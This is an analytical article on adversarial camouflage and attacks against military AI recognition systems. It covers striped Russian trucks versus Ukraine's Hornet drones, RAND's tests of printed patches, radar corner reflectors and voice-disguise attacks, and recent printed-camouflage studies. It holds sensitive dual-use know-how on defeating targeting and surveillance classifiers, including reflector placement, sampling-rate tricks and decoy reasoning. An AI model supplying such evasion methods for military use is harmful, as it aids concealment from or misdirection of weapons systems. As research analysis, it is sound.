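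If the training pictures did come from museums, the wings in them were presumably bare, and the tyres at Olenya would have been a distribution shift. A drone that lost its signal there and had to rely on such a model would have tested the effect of that shift, but no such result is public. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in the same month that drones with machine learning still needed people to identify targets and retrain the models for new surroundings.

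### The Hornet campaign

Recognition software had a larger part in the campaign that Ukraine began against Russian supply trucks in early 2026. One of the campaign's main weapons is the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. It costs $6,000, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) gives an account of the campaign from an anonymous officer of the First Corps Azov, part of Ukraine's National Guard. The basic Hornet has a range of 50 km, which units have extended to up to 250 km by modifying the engine and adding satellite links and other communications. Each unit takes a section of road, receives a list of priority vehicles from intelligence, and sends its drones to hunt for them.

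The Azov officer said that AI steers the drone in terminal guidance and can also identify targets while the drone flies autonomously. It can recognise the type of vehicle and attack without an operator, which lets a crew launch several drones at once. Asked whether the attacks were fully autonomous, the officer first said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then that policy reserves it for the operator alone. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, was firmer, telling RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) draws on several days the journalist spent with a Hornet crew of the Omega special forces. The operator gives a "confirm" command and places a cursor over the vehicle, and the software locks on and flies the drone into it,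 even if the driver speeds up or swerves.

*American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reconstructs the drone's design mainly from Russian examinations of wreckage. The drone has two daylight cameras, one facing forward and one facing down, which can acquire a target at an average distance of 300 to 500 m. The software marks objects on the operator's screen and labels them by type, and the operator chooses among them. The drone then dives from a height of 200 to 300 m. It sometimes misses, for instance when the automatic lock does not account for a small obstacle in the way.

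At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, a Hornet covers 300 to 500 m in 9 to 18 seconds. If the drone is flying straight towards a truck and the software first marks it at that distance, the operator has that long to check the label and decide. If the software doesn't mark the truck, the operator has the same few seconds to notice it unaided. This is easy enough for someone watching one screen, but much harder for someone supervising four drones.

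### Why stripes might work

News outlets had reported on the first striped truck, a Russian KAMAZ, by 30 May 2026, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. A day later, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) identified the Hornet's optical system as the intended target and said nobody had yet reported how well the paint worked. Newdick describes a second pattern, a leaf-like swirl on a Ural truck. Both patterns cover almost the whole vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

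Commentators compared the stripes with dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed, so that their torpedoes missed. Khomenko relays an objection from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express that machine vision doesn't estimate distance and movement the way those crews did. The objection is sound, but it only rebuts the historical argument for the stripes. A Hornet's detector has to classify a patch of the image as a truck or not, and a pattern can still interfere with that.

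Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, was certain that patterns missing from the training pictures would affect a detector's performance. According to RFE/RL, forest-green paint and the "Z" on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a detector in this war. White stripes break up the green, and stripes on the wheels disrupt a shape found in almost every training picture of a truck.

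De Cubber also pointed out that developers deliberately keep military categories narrow, so that a model trained to find military buses does not label school buses as military. This makes it easier for paint to stop a model from recognising a military truck. Broader categories would probably cause the model to flag more civilian vehicles, and RFE/RL notes that civilians use the roads where these drones search for targets.

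The stripes would help most while a drone is still searching for targets, and Newdick suggests that the Russian painters intend this. It has to pick out a truck from everything else in view along kilometres of road, and it may fly past one that scores below the detector's threshold. The stripes can do much less once an operator has chosen the truck, since a tracker can follow it without classifying it. High contrast might even make the truck easier to follow.

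### Why they might not

The most obvious problem with the stripes is that a human operator is unlikely to mistake a zebra-striped truck on a grey road for anything else. Newdick points out that the paint makes the vehicle far more conspicuous than the standard green. A striped truck that the software misses but the operator notices is worse off than a green one that both might have missed. Whether the stripes help therefore depends on how much of the search Ukraine has handed over to software. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026), from Humphreys' own research group, still described battlefield drones as flown by remote human operators.

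Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, argued in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint from France 24, that the paint would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on heat. This objection is weaker for the Hornet, because Shumlianskyi's Hornets carry daylight cameras and the only thermal camera mentioned is an experimental one that Russian sources began to report in early spring 2026. Nick Reynolds, who studies land warfare at RUSI, told France 24 that the result would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the vehicle's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. None of this is public for the Hornet in enough detail to establish how well the paint works.

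Ukraine can also retrain the detector, and the stripes might then become a marker of hostile vehicles. Newdick remarks that nothing else on the battlefield looks like these trucks. That may be true near the front, where there are few civilians, but the Hornet attacks targets up to 250 km behind it. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day, of which 20 are striped military trucks and 2% of the rest have bold stripes or lettering. A detector that reacted to stripes alone would flag the 20 military trucks and about 20 other vehicles, and most of those others would probably be civilian. Marijan warned of this danger, giving the logo on a civilian vehicle as an example. Requiring the shape of a military truck as well as the stripes would remove most of these errors, but the detector would then depend again on the shape that the paint is supposed to break up.

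Russian commentators also had doubts about the paint. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) collected several, including a joke from the military channel Two Majors that the paint would help only if the KAMAZ drove in a herd of zebras. The channel had shown the truck to Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three chatbots recognised both the truck and the camouflage. This informal test is weak evidence about the Hornet, because a chatbot runs on large computers in a data centre and can take several seconds over one picture, while a $6,000 drone has to process video on board with a far smaller model, at a distance where fine stripes start to blur. But it suggests that the paint could become less effective as better models fit onto drones. In the Dutch tests, two models were equally accurate in clear conditions, but the larger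 was about twice as accurate as the smaller once simulated snow was added.

### Reports from the roads

Ukrainian soldiers have dismissed the stripes. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment: "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." The Azov officer told Altman in June that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, although it was hanging nets over roads and posting people with shotguns every 50 metres. In Okunev's July report, a Hornet operator with the call sign Malina would say little about the stripes, but welcomed them and advised the Russians to keep painting.

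Malina's remark could mean that the software has learned to look for stripes, or that operators find the trucks by eye. It could also be a bluff to discourage a measure that works. Okunev's article omits the crew's strike numbers for security reasons, so readers cannot check. It is the latest known first-hand account of striped trucks. Later publications have added arguments but no measurements. In October Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and has since founded a company that develops decoys, wrote that the effect of deception on automated classifiers was a proposal and "not an observed result".

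Even hundreds of strike videos would not show whether the stripes work, because crews film what they attack, and a truck that the software failed to flag and the operator overlooked never appears. Total losses would not show it either. An open-source project, Oko Gora, counted more than 60 burned trucks on two highways in three weeks of May, mostly before the stripes appeared. If the count had dropped in June, the reason could have been nets, shotguns or fewer trucks on the road, and if it had risen, the growing number of drones. The deputy commander of the Omega detachment credited its success to better tactics and intelligence as well as to the Hornet.

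A simple test of the stripes would be to fly the same drone over plain and striped trucks on the same road, in the same light, and count how often the software marks each. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, about 90 passes over each kind of truck would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ukraine could do this in a few days with two trucks and some paint, and may well have done so. Unless Russia has managed to run the software from a captured drone, it has only wreckage and has to guess from its own losses whether the stripes work.

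### Repainting and retraining

The Ukrainians have to repeat the same work for each new pattern. Their drones have to film the new trucks, and someone has to notice that the software is missing them. People then label the images, developers retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at anything else, and the units load the update onto their drones. Humphreys estimated that developers would need thousands of pictures of trucks in the new paint, and pointed out that the Russians could then switch to another design and make them start over. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 images, but they are nearly identical. The model needs images of trucks from different sides, on different roads and in different light, which take many flights to collect. Developers can shorten the work by painting stripes onto computer models of trucks and training on the synthetic images.

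How long the paint protects Russian trucks depends on how quickly Ukraine can update its drones. If Ukraine needs 14 days from the first sighting to the updated drones, and Russia changes its pattern every 60 days, the paint protects a truck for at most 14 days out of 60. If Ukraine needs six months, its drones never catch up. Moore used the six-month figure in 2024 to illustrate how an air force could spend half a year teaching its model about tyres, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day. Moore wanted the soldiers who first notice such a change to be able to label new images themselves and send them off for retraining. The Ukrainian sound-recognition team at Zvook is closer to this, as it needs about a week to record a new type of drone.

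Russia also faces a delay, because it cannot repaint every truck overnight. Suppose it has 5,000 supply trucks and repaints 50 a day. After 14 days, when software trained on images of the first striped trucks arrives, 700 trucks have stripes and the other 4,300 have gained nothing. A new pattern would be more useful if it appeared on a large part of the fleet at once, perhaps as printed covers that crews could put on in an evening. The photographs from late May and June 2026, which show a few trucks in two different styles, look more like local experiments. The zebra stripes and the swirls appeared within days of each other, which is too soon for the swirls to be a response to retrained software, although RFE/RL suggested they might be the next step after the stripes.

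It is also unclear whether the cycle can go on for ever. Newdick suggests the supply of patterns could be endless, and each would take programmers a great deal of time to deal with. But the old images stay in the training set, so a model trained on zebra stripes, swirls and a dozen other designs may learn to identify trucks less by paint and more by shape. The next pattern would then have less effect. Maurin expects something similar for decoys, which may exploit "a window of first exposure" until the software has learned from confirmed examples. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL only that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting.

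Ukraine can also avoid the race by keeping a person on the video link. In the France 24 article, Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, described how jamming pushed developers towards drones that need no link, and then pushed Ukraine back to an older idea, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot interrupt the video these drones send to their pilots, so the paint has to fool a person. But every flight needs a pilot, and the Hornet crews want to launch several drones at once. The more drones each operator watches, the more the operator depends on the software to point out the trucks.

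## RAND's test of attacks on optical, radar and signals recognition

The tyres and stripes in Ukraine look like guesses about what would confuse a classifier. An army could instead compute a pattern to fool the software, and laboratory research suggests that such patterns can defeat most models. In a study for the office of the US defence secretary, RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, examined whether an enemy could do this in the field. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that academic attacks may fail in real situations, and adds that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical.

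In the RAND team's scenario, Blue, the US military, searches for a valuable asset belonging to its enemy, Red, using cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted radio traffic. People can look at only a small part of the data, so software screens it and people then check what the software reports. Red wants its asset to go unreported. The team left out decoys, partly for lack of time and money and partly because the sponsor preferred it. It also left out attacks in which Red alters images inside Blue's network, since an intruder with that much access could do more damage in other ways.

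### How much the attacker needs to know

RAND first measured how much Red loses by not knowing Blue's model. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. Blue's model, a small network, labelled 73% of them correctly. Red attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel a little. When Red lacked Blue's model, it trained a substitute and used that to compute the changes.

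| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training images and network design | 10% |
| Training images only | 16% |
| Network design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

The white-box attack reduced Blue's accuracy by 65 percentage points and the black-box attack reduced it by 55. This small difference is hard to reconcile with one of the study's main findings, that such attacks are difficult partly because of their "high knowledge requirements". Zhang and colleagues suspected that the black-box attack worked so well because CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red can easily train a model very similar to Blue's. They blurred Red's training images to imitate a different sensor, but Blue's accuracy rose only to 20%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten kinds of object. A real enemy's pictures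 would probably differ from Blue's by more than some blur, and the attacks that Szegedy and colleagues moved between models transferred very unevenly.

The team also tried two defences. Blue can divide its training images among several models and switch to a fresh one if Red steals the model in use. But three models trained on a third of the images each were 10% to 12% accurate under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for the single model. Scrambling the pixels of every image in a secret way made Red's attacks much less effective, but also reduced Blue's accuracy by 20% when nobody was attacking.

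### A Jeep in the desert

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (122 m). Almost all the video was 1,920 pixels wide. They had trained one detector on satellite images, one on pictures taken from aircraft and one on drone pictures of a Humvee. They used full knowledge of these detectors to compute patches, which they printed up to 4 feet (1.2 m) square and fixed to the Jeep or laid along its route.

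The patches worked well as long as they were applied digitally. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, the team's technical paper by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), reports that a digital patch cut the Humvee detector's mean average precision (mAP) from 0.71 to 0.02, and that of the detector trained on aircraft pictures from 0.45 to zero. But mAP also falls when a detector reports objects that are not there. Average recall, which measures only how many of the real objects a detector finds, fell from 0.62 to 0.01 for the detector trained on aircraft pictures, but only from 0.77 to 0.73 for the Humvee detector. The Humvee detector was still finding the vehicle but also reporting many false objects.

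Hartnett and colleagues chose a method that maximises the detector's errors of any kind, rather than one designed to hide the object under the patch. They acknowledged that fixing such a patch to a vehicle makes no practical sense as a way to hide it, because the false detections would centre on the vehicle. They still put the patch on a Jeep because driving it around gave them a variety of backgrounds.

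RAND's two accounts of the outdoor results differ. The report says that at a height of about 100 feet (30 m) the patches made the software detect the Jeep as two objects, and that the effect disappeared higher up. The technical paper says that the team found no frame in which the patches worked as intended. Both can be true if splitting the Jeep in two does not count as the intended effect, and a weapon steering towards either half would still have hit the Jeep.

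Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still produced many false detections, so printing had not ruined them. The desert setting was not the cause either, since patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The researchers suspected that scale was the problem. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack completely. The standard remedy is to average over such changes, as Athalye and colleagues did for their turtle. The team tried this on only one patch, with sizes from half to twice the original, and saw no noticeable improvement.

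### What distance does to a patch

The number of pixels that an object spans in a picture is

n = wN / (2d·tan(θ/2))

where w is the object's width, d its distance, N the number of pixels across the picture and θ the camera's angle of view. RAND did not give the angle for its drone. With an assumed angle of 60 degrees and a picture 1,920 pixels wide, the results are:

| Distance | Patch 1 m wide | Truck side 8 m long |
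|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 55 pixels | 443 pixels |
| 122 m (400 feet) | 14 pixels | 109 pixels |
| 300 m | 5.5 pixels | 44 pixels |
| 500 m | 3.3 pixels | 27 pixels |

RAND's largest printed patch would have been about 17 pixels wide in the image at 400 feet, where the drone took most of its footage. The only patch prepared for different sizes was 160 pixels wide, and its preparation covered widths down to 80 pixels. With this camera, a printed patch 4 feet wide would look at least 80 pixels wide only from within about 80 feet (25 m). The test therefore does not show whether a patch prepared for long distances would also have failed.

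Zhang and colleagues, considering aircraft at about 25,000 feet, concluded that Red would need patches at least as large as football fields, and that a vehicle could not carry an effective pattern on its roof or in its camouflage paint. But a detector also needs enough pixels to recognise the vehicle. A detector that recognises a truck at 300 m does so from about 44 pixels. A pattern painted along the whole side of the truck spans the same 44 pixels, and a longer lens enlarges the truck and the pattern equally.

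Distance mainly reduces the detail a camera can record. At 300 m each pixel covers 18 cm, so the camera blurs anything finer. A truck side 8 m long and 3 m high fills roughly 740 pixels, and a patch one metre square fills about 30, while RAND's smaller digital patches had 25,600 pixels. An attacker would therefore have to use a few large blocks of colour spread over the whole vehicle, and it is unclear how much so few blocks can mislead a detector.

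Some patches work from farther away than RAND's limit of 100 feet (about 30 m). Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed printed roof patches about 1.2 m long from about 40 m and 60 m. The patches reduced the detector's score for the presence of a vehicle to between 20% and 34% of normal.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

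RAND also argued against patches on moving vehicles because even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, Blue would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That figure is correct for video at 30 frames per second. A note in the report adds the assumption that errors are uncorrelated, so each frame is an independent chance to identify the vehicle.

But a thirtieth of a second later, the truck, the light and the angle are almost the same, so the detector will probably make the same error. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, a study of driverless cars, Motro and Ghosh (2019) call detections at nearby moments "highly correlated". In their example, a detector had followed a car for some time, missed it three times in a row and then found it again. A tracker that treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance would lower the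 estimated probability that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%, while one designed for persistent failures would lower it only to 87.5%.

Correlation leaves the average at one detection per 100 frames but can make the wait much longer. Consider a drone that watches a truck for ten seconds, or 300 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the detections instead come in runs of 30 frames, perhaps because the pattern fails only from certain angles, a run starts once every 100 seconds on average, so the chance of seeing any part of one within ten seconds is only about 10%. Real detectors probably fall between these cases, since some of their errors are very short. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) found that detectors momentarily lost objects in a few per cent of about 8,000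 video frames.

One detection every 3.3 seconds is also probably too few to follow a vehicle, though RAND assumed it would be enough. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) give recommended settings for a tracker at 30 frames per second. The tracker starts to follow an object after six consecutive detections and drops it after 60 frames without one. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a detection, six in a row would take about a thousand years on average. RAND's "clever processing algorithm" would therefore have to accept isolated detections, which would also make it accept more false alarms. A truck at 60 km/h would travel 56 m in the 3.3 seconds between detections.

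The same settings hinder the patch once the tracker has started to follow the truck. The patch must then fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames, which Jia and colleagues say requires a success rate of more than 98%. No attack they knew of in 2019 came close to that rate. They proposed shifting the detector's box sideways for two or three frames, so that the tracker follows an object that isn't there for up to two seconds. This worked nearly every time when they fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, though they tested it only on recorded video.

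### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through vegetation, but its grey images are so hard for people to read that armies have good reason to use software to interpret them. RAND tested whether corner reflectors could hide vehicles in such images. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back towards its source. Corner reflectors are cheap and portable, and one a foot wide can produce an echo strong enough to obscure nearby objects.

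The team trained a detector to find ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes, and it reached an mAP of 57%. When they added the simulated echo of a reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%. The team concluded that reflectors are a poor tactic because Blue can retrain its detector, and because the bright spots attract attention and may prompt Blue to send a camera.

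The retraining result offers limited reassurance, because the reflectors were at the centre of the vehicle both times. The report describes no test in which Red responds by moving them to one end, which would take a crew a few minutes. The team tried to compute the best positions for three reflectors, but the search method kept getting stuck, and they could check every possible position on only a few images.

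In *SAIPAS*, a later simulation study, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) computed positions and angles for four reflectors on and around a vehicle so that the arrangement would work from any radar direction. It fooled a classifier 69.1% of the time, compared with 7.4% for four reflectors at random positions that covered the same directions. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. RAND tested only central and random positions, so its test could not reveal the roughly ninefold advantage that careful placement gave four reflectors.

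Nobody has published a flight test of such an attack. Red would need good estimates of the radar's specifications and would have to realign the reflectors whenever the vehicle moved relative to its background. RAND argued that AI adds no new weakness to radar, since an enemy with suitable transmitters can add false echoes that fool both people and AI. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people who cannot easily read radar images depend on the software, so an attacker hardly needs to be subtle.

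### Disguising a voice

For signals intelligence, RAND tested software that identifies speakers from recordings and was right 82% of the time on clips of 100 Mandarin speakers. The team compared three crude ways of altering a recording with an attack computed by a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. Lowering the volume cut the software's accuracy to 75%, and adding static cut it to 56%. Reducing the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, was the most effective. A 10% reduction, which listeners do not notice, cut accuracy to 32%. The computed attack lowered it only to 70%.

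This is RAND's only direct comparison between crude and computed methods, and it was uneven because Carlini and Wagner had designed their attack to make transcription software write the wrong words, while RAND used it against software that identifies speakers. Against transcription software, the attack was close to perfect. The team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the software wrote "continue forward", while people heard no difference. But the attack requires full knowledge of the software, and it failed when the team played the altered audio into a microphone and sent it by radio. In another radio test, even unaltered recordings arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe.

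Blue could counter the sampling trick by training on recordings with many sampling rates. It could also look for tampering, since the crude alterations stood out in a statistical comparison with normal recordings, but the computed ones were much harder to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues took this threat more seriously than printed patches. They cited a newer attack, FAKEBOB, which needs only the software's outputs in response to queries and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. Those tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but the team thought such attacks "could be approaching operational relevance".

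### Several sensors at once

RAND's main remedy for all these attacks is sensor fusion. A printed patch that fools a camera does not fool a radar, and recognizing a voice on the radio relies on neither sensor. The simplest form of fusion is a majority vote. If each of three sensors independently finds a truck 80% of the time, at least two of them find it 90% of the time. If a patch then blinds the camera, the other two must both find the truck, which happens 64% of the time. If Blue instead accepted a report from any one sensor, it would still find the truck 96% of the time with the camera blinded, but it would have to check every false alarm from all three.

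Zhang and colleagues used a fatal accident to illustrate how a majority vote among sensors can fail. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds the software changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. By RAND's account, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. RAND recommended software that keeps a running model of surrounding objects and matches each new detection to one of them, whatever the label.

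The report also states that adversarial attacks "are currently limited to a single modality", meaning one type of sensor, but this was out of date before the team finished its research in August 2021. Two months earlier, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had presented an object that goes undetected by a camera and a lidar together. Paint barely affects a lidar, so they altered the shape of ordinary objects such as a traffic cone, which changes both the camera image and the lidar measurements. With full knowledge of the software, they succeeded more than 90% of the time on recorded road scenes. A 3D-printed version went undetected by a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature road scene, it went undetected by both sensors at 85% to 90% of 20 positions.

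Researchers have since added radar. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a 2024 study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. Fusion still helps, because a unified attack is harder than an attack on one sensor (*Agent-OBJ*, 2026), but it is difficult to judge how much harder. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception and found that only a few dealt with fusion and that real-world testing was limited. RAND's combination should be harder to defeat than a car's, because changing a vehicle's shape does not disguise its crew's voices on the radio.

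### How quickly the defender recovers

RAND expected that Red could use an attack only once if Blue discovered it, because retraining a model against a known example is easy. It estimated that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a fix, hours to distribute it as software, and weeks to train people if procedures had to change. The report gives these as general estimates, without measurements, and draws on the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War.

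RAND gave no figure for how long it takes to notice an attack, but wrote that this depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. Noticing the attack is probably the longest delay, because a vehicle that the software misses produces no report for anyone to check. If Blue takes three months to notice a pattern and two weeks to deal with it, halving the two weeks makes little difference. Blue would gain more by having people regularly examine a sample of the video in which the software found nothing.

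### From surveillance aircraft to attack drones

RAND's conclusion is convincing for the case it assumed, in which Blue watches from far away with several kinds of sensor and people check the results. A cheap attack drone works under different conditions. The Hornets in Ukraine acquire their targets at 300 to 500 m with daylight cameras, so there may be no radar reading to check the image against. A pattern also has to work for only a few seconds, but it must keep working as the truck's image grows from about 44 pixels to several hundred.

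RAND's claim that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective is plausible for vehicles, since a camouflage net can be used without knowing anything about the software and can also hide a truck from people. But the Jeep experiment did not compare the patches with nets or paint. Hartnett and colleagues list the missing comparison as a limitation, along with the modest quality of their detectors, each of which took only one to eight hours to train on a graphics processor.

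RAND's omission of decoys matters more. The printed patches failed to hide the Jeep, but in close-up they made the detector report objects that did not exist. An army could lay such patches beside a road to draw drones away from its trucks, if it could make them work at a greater distance. RAND's argument about frames would then favour the attacker, because a decoy can fail in most frames, whereas a patch that hides a truck has to work in nearly all of them. If a decoy worked in only 5% of frames, and each frame were independent, the drone would see a false target every two-thirds of a second on average. A tracker that waits for six detections in a row would reject nearly all of these, but neighbouring frames are correlated, so some false targets would last long enough to pass.

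## Printed camouflage tested against drone and infrared cameras

RAND's printed patches did not hide a Jeep from a drone, but RAND had not computed them to hide anything. Other teams have computed patterns for that purpose, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2020, den Hollander and colleagues laid patches over aircraft in aerial images and found that they worked less well from farther away. In 2022, Du and colleagues put patches on and around real cars and reported that these also misled an overhead detector.

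Work from 2026 covers more kinds of target. Woo and Lee put printed patches on car roofs, or long strips on the ground around the cars, and filmed them from a building and a drone. Shrestha and colleagues computed roof decals from colours their own printer could produce. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, covered a whole model car in a computed pattern, and Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, printed one on a shirt and trousers. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB designed camouflage clothing in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), but tested it only on a computer.

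In the table, AP (average precision) is mAP for a single kind of object, and a lower value means the camouflage hides it better. The control is a similar pattern that was not optimized against a model.

| Study | Target and detector | Digital result | Digital control | Physical test | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Car with roof patch, YOLOv3 | mAP 0.56 → 0.06 | mAP 0.20 | Three cars, 7,351 video frames from about 40 m and 60 m | Score 20% to 75% of normal |
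| Shrestha and colleagues | Vehicle with 2 m decal, four detectors | 3% to 7% missed | 1% to 5% missed | Two die-cast models, 21 pairs of photographs, equivalent to 21–49 m | None missed |
| Lou and colleagues | Car with full-body pattern, YOLOv3 | AP 0.53 → 0.02 | None | 1:24 model car, about 1,200 photographs from 20–50 cm | AP 0.91 → 0.28 |
| Yan and colleagues | Person in printed clothes, Faster R-CNN | 93% missed | None | One person, drone video, height and length not stated | Rates only in a graph |
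| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | Computer-generated person in patterned clothes, YOLOv10 | AP 0.26 to 0.29 | AP 0.59 to 0.70 | None | None |

### What a plain patch does by itself

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the computed roof patch lowered the detector's mAP by 50 points, and a patch of random colours lowered it by 36. Most of the loss therefore came from covering the roof. They did not test a random patch on a real car, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from the computed pattern.

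Their outdoor figures also make it hard to tell how many cars the detector missed. Each figure is the detector's average score with the patch divided by its average score without it. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.25 lowers the average to about 0.23, below most detection thresholds. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.68, still above a threshold of 0.6. The ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 for roof patches were all measured from the building, at about 40 m. From the drone, at about 60 m, the ratios were 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75, and the two weaker results came from cars in direct sun. The caption above these results cites Du and colleagues' 2022 study, so the two studies may share data, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

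Shrestha and colleagues tested their computed decal and a plain decal of the same size against every model. The computed decal made the four detectors miss between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles they had previously found, and the plain decal accounted for between a third and nine tenths of those misses. The computed decal worked much better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing rectangles around objects. One of them lost 77% of the vehicles with the computed decal and 17% with the plain one. However, the drones described so far mostly use detectors.

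The Fraunhofer design is a Voronoi pattern built from 256 points, each with a colour from a fixed palette. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces straight-edged cells like those of splinter camouflage. The computer moves only the points, so it adjusts 512 numbers, compared with 196,608 for an image of the same size in which every pixel can take any colour. This design has the cleanest control, a pattern with the same palette and number of cells, so the arrangement of the cells alone explains why AP fell from at least 0.59 to below 0.3. The pattern had to cover the clothes to have this effect, since a single patch of it on top of a person lowered AP only from 0.45 to 0.38 at best.

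The other two teams had no plain control but compared their patterns with earlier computed ones. Lou and colleagues found that one older full-body pattern lowered the model car's AP from 0.91 to 0.83. Yan and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN missed people wearing four older patterns in 3% to 43% of images. Strange paint or clothing alone therefore does not explain either team's result.

### Why patterns weaken outdoors

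Printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the scanned colours were on average 46% less saturated than requested. They then computed two decals with the same settings, one from screen colours and one from the scanned colours. The decal made from the scanned colours was not weaker overall. Over three repetitions, it was clearly stronger against three of six segmentation models and clearly weaker against two of four detectors, including a small version of YOLOv8.

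The choice of hues mattered more than their number or saturation. Three random palettes that matched the printable one in everything except hue had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% against one segmentation model. The Voronoi pattern was just as sensitive: replacing its whole palette removed almost all of the effect, and changing one colour could weaken the effect by up to 0.17 AP. Printing shifts all the colours at once, so a pattern that looks strong on a screen may be much weaker on fabric or vinyl unless its designers allowed for the shift. Dust and fading might have a similar effect, but neither study tested them.

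A camera captures less of a printed design's fine detail from farther away. At the resolution Shrestha and colleagues used for their computation, a 2 m decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel averages a block of about seven by seven dots of the printed design. In simulated views from almost directly above, the decal hid vehicles from one segmentation model in 69% of cases at heights of 19–30 m, 18% at 30–40 m, 7% at 40–50 m and 4% above 50 m.

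The viewing angle matters about as much. Averaged over all heights, the same decal succeeded in 29% of cases within 10° of the vertical, in 1% between 50° and 60°, and never beyond 60°, where a flat roof appears less than half its true length. A Hornet flying at 250 m that first marks a truck 400 m away sees it from about 51° off the vertical. A roof decal would do little against such a drone, even if the camera could still make out the pattern at that distance.

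Covering every side of the vehicle with the pattern avoids the problem of viewing angle. Lou and colleagues photographed their model car from all around and from two elevations, and the pattern still worked on average. But they photographed the 1:24 model from 20–50 cm away, which corresponds to only 5–12 m from a real car, much closer than the distance at which a drone first sees its target. Yan and colleagues computed their clothing pattern for cameras between 2° and 18° above the horizontal, which suits a low drone flying towards a person but not one looking straight down. They also varied the person's size in the image during the computation. Without that step, the success rate in digital tests fell from 93% to 59%.

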